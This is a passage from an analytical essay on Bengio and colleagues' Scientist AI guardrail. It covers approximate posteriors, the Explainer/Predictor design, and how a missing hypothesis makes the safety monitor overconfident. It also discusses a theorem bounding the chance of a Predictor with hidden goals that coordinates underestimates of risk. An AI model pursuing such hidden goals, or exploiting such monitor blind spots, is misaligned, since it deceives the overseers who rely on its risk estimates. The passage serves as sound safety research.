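They make two assumptions about this second gap. First, the training objective must be zero at $P_n$ and positive everywhere else, which is the counterpart of zero loss for a GFlowNet. Second, as computation grows, the share of real-world queries on which $Q$ and $P_n$ differ noticeably must shrink to zero (Assumption 4.13).

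Bengio and colleagues use the second assumption to prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare (Proposition 4.14). For a tolerance of 0.02, confidence is unjustified if $Q$ exceeds 0.99 while $P_n$ is below 0.98, or if $Q$ is below 0.01 while $P_n$ is above 0.02. In both cases $Q$ and $P_n$ differ by more than 0.01. Such a difference is already assumed to become rare, so the proposition follows directly from the assumption. They leave it to future work to quantify the error that remains after a given amount of computation.

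For rare harms, the absolute difference between $Q$ and $P_n$ is also the wrong measure. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without an answer. If an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.001, the log-odds rise by 2.3, but an absolute error of 0.0009 could hide that rise. The guardrail needs the relative accuracy that a bound on log-imbalances provides, however much computation it uses.

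The argument does not depend on GFlowNets, because Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for the training objective rather than a particular algorithm. They cite DAG-GFlowNet as an early implementation. The component closest to a GFlowNet is the Explainer, which learns to propose statements that might help answer a question. The Predictor then judges how likely these statements are and averages its answer over them. LawZero describes the system on its research page as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. A GFlowNet could serve as the generator.

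### The hypothesis that nobody has found

The main objection to relying on an approximate posterior is that a sampler which misses a hypothesis becomes overconfident. Suppose the probability of an accident is 0.1% under hypotheses that hold 90% of the posterior, and 50% under another hypothesis that holds the remaining 10%. The correct prediction is 5.1%. If the sampler gives the second hypothesis a probability of only 0.01%, it predicts 0.105%, which is too low by a factor of almost 50.

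A sample of 1,000 theories probably does not include the dangerous one, so all the sampled theories agree and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. The on-policy loss of such a sampler can also be very small, as an earlier section showed.

Bengio and colleagues reply that errors from limited computation show up as higher loss or greater uncertainty, so the system can add safety margins or decline to answer. They expect the entropy of $Q$ to reflect this uncertainty, which it does if the Predictor gives substantial probability to several explanations. In the accident example, the entropy is too low because the missing theory is the one that would have made the prediction uncertain. A safety margin helps only if it is based on other information, such as a search for theories that make harm likely.

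They could also answer that, on this author's reading of the design, the Explainer has a different role from a sampler of complete theories. A GFlowNet averages only over the theories it samples, so an undiscovered theory has no influence on the prediction. The Explainer proposes statements, and the Predictor judges whether each one is true. If the Explainer never proposes the statement "the cooling system has a hidden flaw", the Predictor's direct estimate should still allow for that possibility, because averaging over any statement and its negation leaves the answer unchanged in a coherent set of probabilities. But the network may not have learned to allow for the flaw if the statement never came up in training. The design helps with claims that somebody has made, because the Explainer must include the truth of every such claim among its proposals. It has no comparable rule for theories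 that nobody has stated.

Bengio and colleagues use a space of hypotheses that contains every causal model that can be written as a computer program, and they assume that at least one of these models is correct. Under that assumption, the space always includes the right theory, which a scientist's fixed list of theories might omit. If the sampler fails to consider the right theory, the search is usually at fault, unless the prior or the data give that theory too little weight. The sampler's reliability therefore depends much less on the choice of model and more on the accuracy of the approximation.

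In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio goes further and argues that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, although it may withhold knowledge. This follows if $Q$ is close to $P_n$ and $P_n$ is sound, but not from the system's confidence alone.

The objection applies less to the safety argument in the 2026 paper, because that argument concerns hidden goals rather than ordinary mistakes. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated underestimates of risk. They argue that Predictors with this pattern are rare at every level of loss, and that nothing in training favors them because training never rewards consequences. Their theorem bounds the probability of obtaining a dangerous Predictor by the product of two quantities: the share of such Predictors at the worst loss level under random initialization,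 and the factor by which training can increase that share. The theorem explicitly excludes harm from uncoordinated mistakes.

A missing theory can also produce coordinated mistakes, even without a hidden goal. If the guardrail lacks the theory that a certain material becomes unstable when heated, it underestimates the risk in every question about storing, shipping or processing that material. Bengio and colleagues allow for ordinary approximation errors, but they expect harmful patterns among them to be rare because so many answers would have to be wrong together. When many answers depend on the same theory, one omission is enough to make them all wrong. The theorem would still hold, but its bound could be much larger than they expect, and they have not measured either of its two factors for a real system.
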